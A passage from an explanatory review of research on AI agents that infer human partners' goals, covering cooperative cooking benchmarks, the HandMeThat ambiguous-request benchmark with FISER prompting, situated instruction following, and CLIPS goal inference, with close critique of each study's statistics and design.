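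However, the second agent may not have been ProAgent. The appendix has a more detailed version of this table, and its caption identifies the second agent as BayesBeliefAgent without interruptions. A separate comparison with BayesBeliefAgent without interruptions reports exactly the same differences in the gap for every kitchen and group. If the caption is right, both agents used the same tracker, so their equal accuracy is unsurprising. The result would then be cleaner evidence that interruptions reduce the gap, but it would not be evidence about ProAgent's gap.

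The gap also depends on which skills count as fitting. Goel and colleagues listed these in a fixed table before the tests. If the partner is preparing rice, the agent can prepare meat or mushrooms, handle plates or assemble a burrito. Serving isn't on that list, so delivering a finished burrito while the partner makes rice counts as a mistake. Doing the same job as the partner always counts as a mistake too, even when two orders both need rice. No independent raters checked the table, and it doesn't factor in the kitchen layout or what is already cooking. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from good decisions that were scored as mistakes.

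The paper also defines the gap in two ways. In the abstract, it is a share of all decisions, but in the description of the measures, it is a share of the decisions in which the agent read its partner correctly. With an accuracy of 0.78, a gap of 0.41 under the second definition would mean that the agent read its partner correctly but chose poorly in about 32% of all decisions.

### Does the belief belong in the prompt or in the interruption rule?

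BayesBeliefAgent puts the posterior into GPT-4o's prompt and also uses it to decide when to interrupt. Goel and colleagues tested versions with both uses, only one, or neither. The table gives average scores, with ProAgent and the best of three trained agents for comparison. The figures for Forced Coordination are averages over the three groups.

| Kitchen and partners | Both | Interruption only | Prompt only | Neither | ProAgent | Best trained agent |
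|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, Group 1 | 1533 | 1405 | 1190 | 1080 | 732 | 1625 |
| Open, Group 2 | 337 | 305 | 263 | 274 | 388 | 484 |
| Open, Group 3 | 1420 | 1325 | 1110 | 1015 | 549 | 1101 |
| Ring, Group 1 | 663 | 610 | 566 | 212 | 313 | 1124 |
| Ring, Group 2 | 231 | 225 | 264 | 215 | 161 | 935 |
| Ring, Group 3 | 506 | 475 | 439 | 607 | 271 | 1237 |
| Forced Coordination | 14 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 3 | 85 |

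The version with only interruptions averaged 724 points across the Open and Ring kitchens, while the version with only the prompt averaged 639. This fits Riemer and colleagues' finding that a model may use a correct prediction in its prompt poorly. An interruption at least guarantees that the model reconsiders its plan.

The scores vary widely between games, though. With Group 1 in the Open kitchen, the full agent's standard deviation was 410 points. Adding interruptions to the prompt raised the average there by 343 points, with a 95% interval from 75 to 601. The gain with Group 3 in the same kitchen was also distinguishable from zero, but the other changes in score could have been due to chance. There is stronger evidence that interruptions reduce the belief-action gap, which fell clearly in five of the seven comparisons.

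In a few settings, the simpler agents scored higher. With Group 3 in the Ring kitchen, the version with both uses of the posterior removed scored 607, with a standard deviation of 582, about 100 more than the full agent. With Group 2 in the Open kitchen, ProAgent beat the GPT-4o version of BayesBeliefAgent by 51 points, contrary to the paper's statement that BayesBeliefAgent outperformed it in every layout. The language-model agents hardly scored in Forced Coordination, so differences of a few points there mean very little.

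About two fifths of BayesBeliefAgent's lead over ProAgent doesn't come from its tracker. Across the Open and Ring kitchens, ProAgent averaged 402 and the full BayesBeliefAgent averaged 782. A version without tracking or interruption, the two uses of the posterior, still averaged 567.

The prompts may explain this. In these tests, ProAgent had to reply with a single action and no analysis. The other agent was also given a summary of the rules, and it had to write one line about its teammate's role and another about the teammate's next action before its own plan. GPT-4o did this even in the version without a tracker. In ProAgent's original tests, removing both the written analysis and the guess about the teammate had cut its score by about half.

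### Two interruptions a game

Interrupting more often might work just as well as interrupting at the right moment. Goel and colleagues compared three other rules for when to interrupt, using the same planner and prompt. The table shows the results with Group 1 in the Open kitchen.

| When the agent replans | Score | Replans per game |
|---|---|---|
| Teammate contradicts the current estimate | 1533 | 2 |
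| Every ten steps | 1490 | 43 |
| Teammate completes a skill or holds a relevant item | 1510 | 169 |
| A separate language model recommends it | 1480 | 119 |

The scores are practically the same, so the contradiction rule's advantage is that it needs far fewer extra calls to the language model, which saves money and time. It doesn't reliably produce better cooking, and sometimes it seems to miss useful chances to replan. With Group 2 in the Open kitchen, the contradiction rule scored 337, while replanning every ten steps scored 515. With Group 1 in the Ring kitchen, it scored 663, while using the separate language model's recommendations scored 721.

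Two interruptions also seem too few to explain such a large effect. A skill ends after 30 steps at most, so two interruptions directly change no more than about 60 of the 2,400 steps. Yet with Group 1 in the Open kitchen, the full agent scored 343 points more than the version without interruptions, and its belief-action gap was 0.17 instead of 0.43. An early change of plan could affect much of what follows, such as by keeping two cooks from getting stuck in the same routine. Tracing the improvement to particular interruptions would be the obvious way to settle this, but the paper doesn't do so.

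### Why ProAgent now trails trained agents

At least one trained agent outscored BayesBeliefAgent in eight of the nine combinations of kitchen and partner group, and at least one outscored ProAgent in all nine. ProAgent had beaten most of the trained agents in its original tests, but the results are compatible because the later experiment changed both the game and the agents ProAgent was compared with.

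The earlier trained agents were often brittle. Gessler and colleagues played with several of them, including ones trained by self-play and population-based training, in Cramped Room, the easiest of the original kitchens. When a person put plates on several counters, the agents sometimes stood in corners or repeatedly picked up and put down the same onion, even though they had all the skills they needed to make soup. ProAgent could beat such agents without reading its partner especially well.

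The later comparison includes stronger baselines. GAMMA trains with varied partners generated by a model of recorded play. TALENTS also sorts partners into types and updates its estimate of its current partner's type during the game. Both agents trained in the burrito game, while the language-model agents received only instructions.

The burrito game is also harder to plan for. Zhang and colleagues had tested ProAgent on onion soup with six main skills, whereas the burrito agents choose from 27 and must deal with two recipes, dirty plates and fires. ProAgent also assumes that its partner is a sensible cook, so its guesses are likely to be wrong more often when the partner has learned to avoid washing plates. These differences and the shorter replies in the new tests are all plausible reasons for ProAgent's decline, but no experiment separates their effects.

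Using a newer language model didn't narrow the gap between ProAgent and BayesBeliefAgent. Across the Open and Ring kitchens, ProAgent averaged 402 with GPT-4o and 383 with GPT-5.2. BayesBeliefAgent averaged 782 and 783 with the same models, and its belief-action gap changed by no more than 0.03 in any setting. Goel and colleagues don't report how much reasoning GPT-5.2 did before it answered, which could matter because reasoning helped so much in the maze experiment. Hypothetical Minds, which keeps and scores hypotheses about its partner, did about as well as ProAgent.

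The partner can also do much of the adapting. When Goel and colleagues paired the agents in the Open kitchen, ProAgent scored 1934 with TALENTS, and BayesBeliefAgent scored 1917 with TALENTS. TALENTS was revising its estimate of its partner throughout these games, so it may have compensated for ProAgent's failure to react. In the Ring kitchen, ProAgent scored 721 with TALENTS, and BayesBeliefAgent scored 1792.

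## Does working out the speaker's intention help with ambiguous household requests?

In most cooking games nobody speaks, but people at home ask for things and leave out details they expect the listener to know already.

*HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2023) is a benchmark of ambiguous household requests. A simulated person starts a job, such as packing books into a box, then stops partway and says something like "Could you pass that from the sofa?" The robot agent has a record of everything the person did but isn't told what the job is. It has to pick the right object from more than 200 in the house and bring it over. The benchmark is all text, so the agent doesn't have to recognize anything by sight.

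### How the benchmark makes a request ambiguous

A program writes the requests. It picks a goal from templates based on household tasks that people described for an earlier benchmark, and a planner works out how to reach the goal efficiently. The program cuts the plan off partway and decides what the simulated person will ask for. It prefers objects that save the person many steps and take few details to describe:

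P(object description) ∝ exp(3 × steps saved − 1.5 × number of details)

The program then sets how many of those details the person will say aloud. It uses the Rational Speech Acts model, in which speakers choose their words by imagining how a listener will interpret them. The number of details spoken determines the benchmark's four difficulty levels.

- At level 1, the words are enough. The person asks for the red box, and there is only one.
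- At level 2, the agent also needs the person's goal. The person has just put a document in a box and says "Please give me the dusty one." Dozens of things in the house are dusty, but only one of them is a document.
- At level 3, the agent must also consider why the person chose those words. There are books all over the room and a single coat, which is on the sofa with one of the books. Both would be useful. If the person asks for "that from the sofa", they probably mean the book, because someone who wanted the coat could simply have said "the coat".
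- At level 4, several objects still fit after all this reasoning. The person needs one more fruit for a picnic and wants an apple, but a banana would also complete the job.

A small calculation shows how level 3 works. Suppose there is a book on the sofa, another on the shelf, and a coat on the sofa, all equally likely to be what the person wants. With the benchmark's settings, the probability that a speaker uses a phrase is

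P(phrase | object) ∝ exp(2 × [log P(object | phrase) − number of details])

A listener who takes "the one from the sofa" literally would give the sofa book and the coat a probability of 50% each. A speaker who expects this and wants the coat says "the coat" 72% of the time and "the one from the sofa" 18% of the time. A speaker who wants the sofa book has no short phrase that identifies it, and says "the one from the sofa" 39% of the time. So the listener should give the book a probability of 0.39 / (0.39 + 0.18), or about 69%. If the speaker expects the listener to reason like this, and the listener knows it, the probability rises to 85%. The benchmark runs ten rounds.

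Some episodes in the first version were impossible to solve. For example, if someone packing fruit and a drink for a picnic has only handled fruit so far, their actions don't show whether they will want milk or juice. Version 2 therefore stops the person at points where the earlier actions give a clue to the next object. It has 116,146 episodes, covers 25 kinds of goal and includes only requests to fetch something.

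### Inferring the task before planning it

An agent given an ambiguous request can plan its actions directly, or it can first work out which object the person means. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares these approaches using a method called FISER (Follow Instructions with Social and Embodied Reasoning). In the social step, the agent turns the vague request into a definite task, such as handing over document 2. In the embodied step, it plans the actions, such as going to the sofa, picking up document 2, and returning to hand it over. In an optional earlier step, the agent infers which part of the person's overall plan needs help, such as putting all the documents in a box.

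The researchers tested this with GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023, using four prompts. The plain prompt describes the house, the person's actions and the request, then asks for a list of actions. The engineered prompt adds a reminder to open closed containers, a list of all 25 possible goals and a solved example. The third prompt also asks which object the person wants before asking for the actions, and the fourth begins by asking what the person is doing. The agent gets one attempt, so it can't succeed by bringing one object after another. The table shows success rates in percent.

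| Level | Plain prompt | Engineered prompt | Task inferred first | Plan and task inferred first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 82 | 80 | 77 |
| 2 | 16 | 25 | 36 | 34 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 | 18 | 17 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 17 | 20 |

Inferring the task raised GPT-4's success rate on all three kinds of ambiguous request, though the model still failed on most requests. Adding the person's plan helped only at level 4, and only by 3 points.

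The paper doesn't give the number of episodes behind these scores, but 100 per level is a reasonable guess, because every GPT-4 score is a whole percentage and the researchers' separate analysis of failures used 100 episodes. In that case, the 11-point gain at level 2 has a 95% interval from about −2 to 24 points. The 8-point gain at level 4 is equally uncertain, and the 5-point gain at level 3 could easily be luck. Across the three ambiguous levels combined, GPT-4 would have succeeded in 47 of 300 episodes without the inference step and 71 of 300 with it, a gain of 8 points with an interval from about 2 to 14. So the step probably helped, but the data can't show at which level it helped most. The 3-point gain from inferring the plan would amount to three episodes.

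The gain might also come from writing out any reasoning before acting. The inference prompts have the model do this, while the solved example in the engineered prompt goes straight to the actions. Writing before acting had helped ProAgent in the kitchen whether or not the text was about its teammate. But the extra writing didn't help with level 1 requests, which need planning but no inference about the person. That makes it more likely that GPT-4 gained from thinking about what the person wanted. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning about the route alone would have tested this directly.

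### Why a small trained model can beat people

Wan and colleagues also trained a network from scratch on the benchmark. With about 5 million parameters, it is tiny compared with language models, but it did far better than GPT-4. The next table compares the network with people and with the original benchmark study's simple rule, which assumes that the person wants another object of the kind they have already been handling.

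| Level | Trained model, no inference | Trained model, task inferred | Trained model, plan and task inferred | "More of the same" rule | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 89 | 72 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 55 | 74 | 74 | 64 | 80 |
| 3 | 36 | 52 | 52 | 39 | 40 |
| 4 | 38 | 43 | 51 | 29 | 30 |

The gain from inference is much more certain here than for GPT-4, since most scores varied by only a point or two between training runs. But the versions with inference also received more information during training, because they learned from labels identifying the object the person wanted, while the basic version learned only from correct actions. A version that learned inference and planning together from those labels reached 74% at level 2. Training the two parts separately added almost nothing there, but it raised the level 1 score from 74% to 89%. Most of the benefit for ambiguous requests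 therefore came from teaching the model what people meant, while training the parts separately mainly helped it plan.

At levels 3 and 4, the trained model scored higher than people, but it had the advantage of roughly 104,000 training episodes generated by the same program as the test. When several fruits would complete the picnic, nothing in the scene identifies the right one. A model can still do better than a random guess if it has learned which objects the program tends to select and how it usually describes them. The human participants were introduced to the objects, locations and tasks, but had no comparable chance to learn these patterns.

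Level 3 is also unfair to human listeners, because the program chooses the simulated person's words as if the listener already knew that person's exact goal. The words can therefore leave out details that someone who has only watched the person would need. Wan and colleagues acknowledged this flaw in the original benchmark study and said that the proper calculation, over every goal a listener might consider, would take too long.

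The human scores are also imprecise. The first version of the benchmark used 25 human episodes per level, but the study doesn't report the number for version 2. It can't be 25, because 30% of 25 isn't a whole number, and the scores of 100%, 80%, 40% and 30% suggest ten. With ten episodes, the true human success rate at level 4 could be between about 7% and 65%, so the trained model's 43% might not be better than the human rate.

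A high score at the hard levels is therefore poor evidence that a model understands people, because the model may only have learned how this particular simulated speaker behaves. The model's results on the older version of the benchmark are consistent with this. On episodes with the same kinds of goal, it scored 28% at level 3 on the older version and 52% on version 2, although some of the gap must come from the older version's unsolvable episodes. Level 2 is the most useful test of inference, because the person's goal and words together determine the answer and people usually find it.

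The "more of the same" rule also outperforms GPT-4 at level 2. The rule has a built-in planner and direct access to the exact state of every object, so it hardly ever fails at the physical part of the task. Dividing GPT-4's level 2 score by its 80% success rate at level 1 roughly corrects for this advantage, but the result is 45%, still well below the rule's 64%.

### Planning errors, redundant help and a radish

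Wan and colleagues sorted the failures in 100 level 2 episodes into three kinds, and a failure could count as more than one kind. In about a fifth of the episodes, GPT-4 made a planning error, such as going to a place where the object wasn't, leaving out a step or attempting an invalid action. This matches its 20% failure rate at level 1. Some attempts would therefore have failed even if GPT-4 had always known what the person wanted.

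GPT-4 sometimes gave redundant help, bringing an object that was already where it belonged or even one that the person had just put down. The record of the person's actions contains the information needed to avoid this. For example, an agent that handed back a book the person had just packed would have recognized that the task involved books but missed that this one was done.

In other cases, GPT-4 misjudged the intention. One person was preparing soup, and GPT-4 fetched a radish because "radish is a component of some soups". This was wrong because none of the benchmark's 25 goals involves cooking, though the guess would be sensible in an ordinary kitchen. The engineered prompt lists those goals, so GPT-4 could have ruled out cooking. However, asking it to choose the person's goal from the list first slightly lowered its score at level 2.

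Some of the listed goals are also odd. "Loading the dishwasher" means putting tableware in the sink, and putting away Halloween decorations includes moving every vegetable of a certain kind to a cabinet. Knowledge of real households can mislead an agent here, so it is hard to tell how much of GPT-4's poor score comes from weak inference about people and how much from unfamiliar rules.

The trained model largely avoided planning errors and redundant help, so most of its remaining failures came from choosing the wrong object. At level 4, it identified the right object 68% of the time but succeeded in only 43% of episodes, while at level 1 the figures were 93% and 89%. A vague request shouldn't make an object harder to fetch once the model has identified it, so the wider gap at level 4 is puzzling. One possible explanation is that the accuracy figure counts every step of an episode, including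 the easy ones after the robot has picked up the right object, but the paper doesn't include this detail.

In a further experiment, the researchers removed irrelevant objects from the description of the house. GPT-4 then succeeded just under 85% of the time, but its score dropped sharply as they put the objects back. They conclude that GPT-4 has trouble picking out what matters in a crowded scene. However, their filter used the person's true goal, so it gave away part of the answer as well as shortening the text. Removing the same number of objects at random, while keeping the right one, would have shown how much the length of the description mattered.

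### HandMeThat with GPT-5

In *CEMIR vs. FISER*, Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026) ran the FISER prompts on GPT-5, the smaller GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5-Nano, and the open model Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. They used 400 episodes from version 2, 100 at each level. Their alternative method, CEMIR, adds a short written scene and a generated picture for each of the person's actions. A language model writes the scenes from the episode's text and an image generator draws them, so neither the scenes nor the pictures contain new observations of the house.

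The two methods did about equally well. None of the 16 comparisons, one for each model at each level, showed a statistically significant difference. Success depended mainly on the model and on how ambiguous the request was. The researchers suggest that pictures add little when the text already describes every object. This seems right, since a picture of someone packing books shows nothing that the sentence leaves out.

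This result is weaker evidence about the value of inference. CEMIR doesn't use FISER's separate reasoning steps, so its equal performance may mean that newer models infer the task without a special prompt. But the added scenes could also have helped by drawing the model's attention to what the person was doing. With 100 episodes per level, the comparison could also have missed a real difference of several points. Running GPT-5 on the episode text alone, without the reasoning steps or the added scenes, would separate these possibilities.

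### When the answer depends on where the person goes

In HandMeThat, the person stops and waits after asking for help. *Situated Instruction Following* (Min, Puig and colleagues, 2024) tests requests whose meaning becomes clear only as the person moves. A simulated robot first explores a furnished house. The person then says something like "Bring me a cup. I will be washing my face", and starts walking. If there are two bathrooms, the robot has to watch which way the person goes.

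The benchmark has two other kinds of task for comparison. In the static tasks, neither the person nor the object they want moves after the robot has explored. In the moved-object tasks, the person has taken the object somewhere else and gives only a hint, such as "I put it in the living room."

One agent uses GPT-4o and chooses a new skill each time the last one ends. While the person is walking, the program also prompts GPT-4o every 20 time steps to check whether there is enough evidence about where they are going. If there isn't, the robot keeps following them. The other agent uses GPT-3.5 and plans once, at the start.

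The main measure rewards short routes as well as success:

score = success × L* / max(L, L*)

L is the length of the robot's route, and L* is the length of a reference route. A robot that succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary gets half the credit. The table shows results in houses outside the training set, with 40 tasks of each kind and perfect object recognition.

| Task | GPT-4o: success | GPT-4o: route score | GPT-3.5: success | GPT-3.5: route score |
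|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 90% | 81 | 58% | 56 |
| Object has moved | 68% | 52 | 40% | 32 |
| Person is moving | 58% | 38 | 40% | 25 |

Both agents did worse when they had to work out where the person or the object had gone. The success rates are a fairer guide than the route scores, which exaggerate the problem when the person is moving. The reference route comes from a planner that already knows the destination and never follows anyone, so in a house with two possible bathrooms, a robot loses points for watching even if it watches only long enough to be sure which one is right.

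On the validation tasks where the person was moving, GPT-4o succeeded in 75% of the tasks with an ambiguous destination but only 15% of those with a clear one. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 65% and 4%. The agents kept deciding that they lacked evidence even when only one room was plausible. A clear task counts as a failure if the robot follows the person for more than 50 time steps, so a robot could have delivered the cup and still failed the task.

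Judging by the averages, about 30 of the 80 validation tasks with a moving person seem to have been clear. If GPT-4o had done as well on those as on the ambiguous ones, the gap between the moving-person tasks and the static tasks would have shrunk by more than half. Its biggest weakness was failing to recognize when it already had enough information.

The prompt may have encouraged this caution, because it repeatedly warns that observations could be outdated, wrong or missing, and adds that the human "may be nuanced or ambiguous". The description of the person's movement is also crude. It comes from a short routine that extends the line of their recent steps and lists every room that lies mostly ahead. In one example, the person had said they would be washing vegetables, and after 102 time steps the prompt still listed five rooms they might be walking towards. Several rooms on the robot's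 map also appeared to have a refrigerator, so finding the kitchen wasn't simple. Min and colleagues didn't test a less cautious prompt or a better description of the person's path.

The opposite mistake also occurred in the ambiguous tasks, where GPT-4o often stopped following too soon because it treated what it had already seen as enough. A general instruction to be more or less cautious would therefore fix one problem and worsen the other.

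A real robot would face further difficulties. When the agent relied on learned object recognition and handled objects imperfectly, GPT-4o's success rate with a moving person in unfamiliar houses fell from 58% to 18%. Even a perfect planner succeeded only 63% of the time under those conditions.

### Asking instead of guessing

A person who can't tell which fruit a friend wants for a picnic will usually ask, but in all the FISER tests the agents get one attempt and can't ask questions. Wan and colleagues also barred human participants from asking questions in the original HandMeThat tests, to keep the comparison with the trained models fair. Level 4 scores therefore measure how well people and models guess when, by the benchmark's own definition, they need more information.

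HandMeThat lets a robot ask about an object's type, color, size or location, or whether the person wants, for instance, a dusty one. The program answers from the full description the simulated person had in mind before leaving details out. If that description doesn't mention color, the program replies that any color is fine. The robot can also ask the person to state the request clearly, and it then gets a complete answer such as "I mean the sliced apple on the table." If every question carried the same penalty, this would nearly always be the best one to ask. The designers suggest applying a penalty for each detail instead, so that a robot benefits from asking only about what it doesn't know.

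How useful a question is depends on how well the robot can guess. Suppose the robot scores 10 points for bringing the right object and none for the wrong one, and loses 2 points for asking a question that settles what the person wants. A clear answer in effect turns an ambiguous request into a level 1 request, on which GPT-4 with the inference step succeeded 80% of the time. Asking therefore scores an average of 0.80 × 10 − 2 = 6 points. Guessing averages 3.6 points at level 2, 1.8 at level 3 and 1.7 at level 4, so GPT-4 should ask at all three levels. At level 1, it should act without asking, which averages 8 points.

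The trained model should ask less often. With its 89% success rate at level 1, asking would be worth 6.9 points, which is more than guessing is worth at levels 3 and 4 but less than the 7.4 points it is worth at level 2. Better inference spares the person questions they have already answered through their actions. The point values are invented, and the penalty for interrupting might need to be larger when the person's hands are full.

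Min and colleagues likewise note that clarification is sometimes necessary but has drawbacks, and they chose tasks that an attentive agent could solve without it. Their results suggest that the same kind of agent would have difficulty deciding when to ask. GPT-4o often treated the evidence as insufficient when the destination was clear, so it might well have requested unnecessary clarification if given the chance.

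To decide well whether to ask a question, an agent needs to know how likely its best guess is to be right. In the example with GPT-4, asking is worthwhile only when the agent has less than a 60% chance of delivering the right object without asking. FISER's prompts tell GPT-4 to name one object but don't request a probability. GPT-4's explanation for the radish contained no sign of doubt, so an agent that asked only when its written reasoning sounded unsure would have fetched the radish without asking. CLIPS, which combines a language model with inverse planning, calculates probabilities for the person's possible goals from both their actions and their words.

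## Does inferring the goal beat carrying out the words of an instruction?

FISER's tests compared prompts with and without an inference step, but none of the agents simply carried out the words of a request. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) compared goal inference directly with literal instruction following. Its goal-inferring agent, CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search), uses a language model for only one small job.

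The main setting is a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems. A person and a robot share a grid with four colored gems, some of them behind locked doors. The person wants one gem, and the robot doesn't know which. Each key opens one door of its own color and then disappears. The robot can't pick up gems, but it can fetch keys, hand them over and unlock doors. In one puzzle, the person walks partway toward a gem and says "Can you pass me the red key?" The grid has three red keys, so the robot has to work out which one the person needs.

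The second setting is VirtualHome, a simulated household where the person might be laying a table, collecting ingredients or setting out drinks. In one problem, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives" without saying how many. The agent can infer from the plates that the person wants three of each.

### How CLIPS models the speaker

CLIPS models the person as planning for both players. The modeled person chooses a gem, works out what each player should do to reach it efficiently, follows their own part of the plan and expects the robot to do the rest. As in ordinary inverse planning, this person usually makes good moves but sometimes strays, and CLIPS uses a range of values for how reliable they are.

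The person may also say a short part of the plan aloud. To model this, CLIPS runs the plan forward and keeps only the actions worth mentioning, such as handing over a key or unlocking a door. In the gridworld, it then randomly selects up to three of these actions and combines them into a command in formal notation. One command might be for the robot to hand the person a red key.

A language model estimates how likely a speaker would be to express that command in the exact words the person used. For the gridworld, Tan and colleagues used a model from the GPT-3 family with 6.7 billion parameters, prompted with 18 examples of commands and matching sentences. Several commands could lie behind one sentence, so CLIPS adds up the possibilities:

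P(words | plan) = Σ P(words | command) × P(command | plan)

CLIPS is designed to handle incomplete requests, because people mention only part of the plan. In one puzzle, the person needs two red keys but asks for only one, and CLIPS fetches both.

### Combining words and movements

CLIPS starts with every goal equally likely and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. Leaving out the uncertainty about the plan itself, the calculation is

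P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(person's actions | plan) × P(words | plan)

Suppose the person could want the yellow, red or blue gem. The yellow and red gems require a red key, and the blue gem requires a blue key. The person walks left, which has a probability of 0.30 if they want yellow or blue and 0.05 if they want red. They then ask for the red key. Let this sentence have a probability of 0.01 under the yellow and red plans and 0.0001 under the blue plan. (These numbers are invented.)

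| Evidence used | Yellow gem | Red gem | Blue gem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement only | 46% | 8% | 46% |
| Words only | 50% | 50% | Under 1% |
| Both | 85% | 14% | 1% |

The movement makes red unlikely and the words make blue unlikely, so together they point to yellow.

The assistant must leave its own past actions out of this calculation. Suppose one gem is in the open and another is behind a door that the assistant would have to unlock. The assistant waits for three turns because it doesn't know what to do. The person's plan would have it wait each turn with a probability of, say, 0.9 if they wanted the open gem and 0.2 if they wanted the locked one. If the assistant counted its own waiting as evidence, it would give the open gem a probability of 0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.2³), or 99%. It would then conclude that the person needs no help and go on waiting.

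CLIPS updates only on what the person does and says. The robot chooses its own actions, so it would be a mistake to treat them as if the person's plan had produced them. CLIPS still takes account of how the robot has changed the grid, since an open door changes what the person should do next.

### Choosing which key to fetch

CLIPS doesn't simply assume the most likely goal is correct. For each action it could take, it calculates the expected cost of reaching the person's goal and chooses the action with the lowest:

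expected cost of an action = Σ P(goal) × cost of reaching that goal after the action

Suppose there are two red keys and two possible goals, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

| | Goal 1 (0.7) | Goal 2 (0.3) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch key A | 4 | 12 | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 12 = 6.4 |
| Fetch key B | 10 | 5 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 |

The robot fetches key A. If the probability of goal 1 is p, the two keys are equally good when 4p + 12(1 − p) = 10p + 5(1 − p), which gives p = 7/13, or about 0.54. Below that, the robot should fetch key B. At p = 0.52, it fetches key B even though goal 1 is slightly more likely, because the wrong key is worse than the right one by 7 if the person wants goal 2 and by only 6 if they want goal 1.

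In one of the study's puzzles, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, and there are two. CLIPS assigns a higher probability to the blue gem being the goal than the green one, but it unlocks the door that leads to both gems. Tan and colleagues also tried a version that picks a goal at random according to the probabilities and follows the plan for that goal. This version unlocked the less useful door 66% of the time, and its plans were 9% longer across all the gridworld puzzles.

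One weakness of the rule is that it never chooses an action just to learn more about the goal. CLIPS can't ask questions, and Tan and colleagues suggest adding this ability.

### The comparison with a literal follower

The researchers wrote 30 gridworld problems and 25 VirtualHome problems. In each, the person acts for a while and gives an instruction, and the agent then has to help. In ten of the VirtualHome problems, the person gives more than one instruction.

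The literal follower lists the commands that are possible in the current scene, uses a language model to score how well the person's words fit each one, and carries out a command that fits. It ignores the person's movements and possible goals. If several keys match the words, one version picks among them at random and the other picks the one that satisfies the request most efficiently. The researchers simplified the task for both versions, for example by shortening "I'm getting the red key, can you get the blue key?" to the part addressed to the robot.

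Two more agents use CLIPS's inference, but one gets only the words and the other only the movements. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 from late 2023 that accepts images, got the rules, a picture of the grid and the instruction. The table also includes 100 human raters, who each judged 15 of the gridworld problems. "Right help" is the share of the needed keys, doors or household items that the agent chose, and plan lengths are relative to those of CLIPS.

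| Agent | Gridworld: probability of true goal | Gridworld: right help | Gridworld: plan length | VirtualHome: probability of true goal | VirtualHome: right help | VirtualHome: plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 1.00 | 0.63 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 83% | 1.26 | 0.37 | 96% | 1.33 |
| Movements only | 0.31 | 40% | 1.68 | 0.25 | 84% | 1.30 |
| Literal, cheapest match | – | 54% | 1.55 | – | 70% | 1.48 |
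| Literal, random match | – | 47% | 1.54 | – | Same agent | Same agent |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 37% | – | – | – | – |
| Human raters | 0.67 | 85% | – | – | – | – |

Plans were about one and a half times as long with a literal follower in both settings. The standard errors were no more than 0.11, so chance results on a few problems don't explain the difference. The person's own costs rose by a similar amount.

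With four gems, an agent that knew nothing would give the true goal a probability of 0.25. GPT-4V and the agent that saw only movements barely did better than that in the gridworld. No agent could reach 1, because some problems don't contain enough evidence to identify a single gem.

Inferring the goal didn't always beat following the instruction literally. In the gridworld, the agent that ignored the instruction and inferred goals from movements alone produced slightly longer plans than the literal followers, although the difference was within the error bars.

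The agent that saw only words received the same sentence as the literal follower, but inferred which goal and plan would lead someone to say it. This removed about half of the literal follower's extra plan length in the gridworld and about a third in VirtualHome. Letting the agent also observe the person's movements removed the rest.

CLIPS's answers also closely matched the human raters' answers. Its probabilities for the gems correlated at 0.93 with the raters' average judgments, and its choices of help at 0.96, compared with 0.85 and 0.87 for the median rater. CLIPS's interpretations therefore seem natural to people, at least in these puzzles.

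### How far the result goes

The problems were hard for an agent that follows instructions literally. In every gridworld problem, the instruction either fits several objects or mentions only some of what the person needs. No group of problems has clear and complete instructions, so the study can show how much inference helps when instructions are ambiguous or incomplete, but not how often that happens.

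The literal follower also stops helping once it has carried out the command, so the person has to finish alone in the gridworld or collect the remaining items alone in VirtualHome. CLIPS keeps helping until the person reaches the goal. Stopping early must therefore account for some of the extra plan length, even when the literal follower understood the command correctly. Testing an agent that carried out the command and then helped with whatever the person did next would have separated the effect of stopping early from that of misunderstanding the command.

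In real life, the person could also speak again, telling a robot that brought one red key, "I need the other one too." Tan and colleagues allowed only one instruction in the gridworld because further information would have made the goal trivial to infer. That makes sense for a test of inference, but it prevents the person from correcting a literal assistant's mistakes as they usually would.

Letting an agent keep watching also makes a big difference. In the main test, the agents stopped updating their estimates of the goal after the instruction, so that they had the same information as the raters. When the agent that saw only movements could keep watching, its plans shrank from 1.68 to 1.15 times the length of CLIPS's original plans in the gridworld, and from 1.30 to 1.03 times in VirtualHome. The instruction helped mostly by letting an agent start earlier.

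CLIPS also benefits from a simulated person who behaves much as its model assumes people do. That person follows a plan for both players and gives up on the robot only when the robot seems to be acting at random. CLIPS inferred the wrong goal in only one gridworld problem, where the person's moves were inefficient for reaching the gem they wanted. The raters interpreted the scenes much as CLIPS did, which is somewhat reassuring, but they judged only instructions that the researchers had written. Nobody tested whether CLIPS correctly interprets instructions that people make up while pursuing their own goals.

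The researchers also fitted the system to each setting by hand. They chose which actions a speaker would mention, and in VirtualHome they left out commands that describe the speaker's own actions because no test problem contained any. These are reasonable ways to save computation, but they make the scores weak evidence of how CLIPS would do in a new setting without similar preparation.

The most serious limit is that CLIPS considers only the goals on a list it is given, which contains either four gems or 6 to 12 household outcomes. Suppose someone wanted to set the table with plates and spoons, but the list included only plates with forks and knives. CLIPS would still divide all the probability among the listed goals, so it could become confident in the wrong table setting. An agent that followed instructions literally would fetch the spoons when asked.

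Hosseynzadeh and colleagues identify this dependence on hand-written goals as a limitation of Bayesian methods. CLIPS still needs the full list of goals, so their description of it as part of a move away from this dependence is true only of how it handles language. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes BALI, a method that tries to remove the list. BALI infers open-ended goals from a person's actions and stated preferences, and asks a question only when the expected information is worth the interruption. Ghose and colleagues report steadier goal predictions and significantly fewer mistakes than their baselines.

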